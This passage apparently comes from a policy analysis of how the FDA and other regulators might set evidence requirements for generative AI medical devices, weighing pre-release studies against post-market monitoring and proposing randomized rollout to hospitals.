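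The FDA's discussion paper leaves open how much evidence developers need. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the paper ranks devices by risk but doesn't specify what testing each level requires. Lenz's *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) reports that the FDA also asks for advice on endpoints and sample sizes. Abou Mrad and colleagues add that the paper doesn't specify what evidence a developer needs for a change chosen by an AI judge. They propose prospective studies for broad, high-risk changes that are hard to reverse, and a blinded comparison with careful monitoring for narrow, low-risk ones.

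Other regulators may not examine such systems at all. Kenya's Pharmacy and Poisons Board decided that the system in the Kenyan trial was outside its remit.

The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices approved, supports doing so. It argues that a study before release tests only one version of a model on one group of patients, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. Lenz reports that the FDA has been reluctant to do this in practice.

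Monitoring can find new failures, as Innolitics says, but the methods under discussion could all miss a mistake that the experts share. Those methods are repeating the exam, having clinicians review samples of answers, and watching for changes in performance. A company that also tracked deaths and complications would still need a comparison group to tell whether the device had changed them. Releasing the device to hospitals in random order would provide one.
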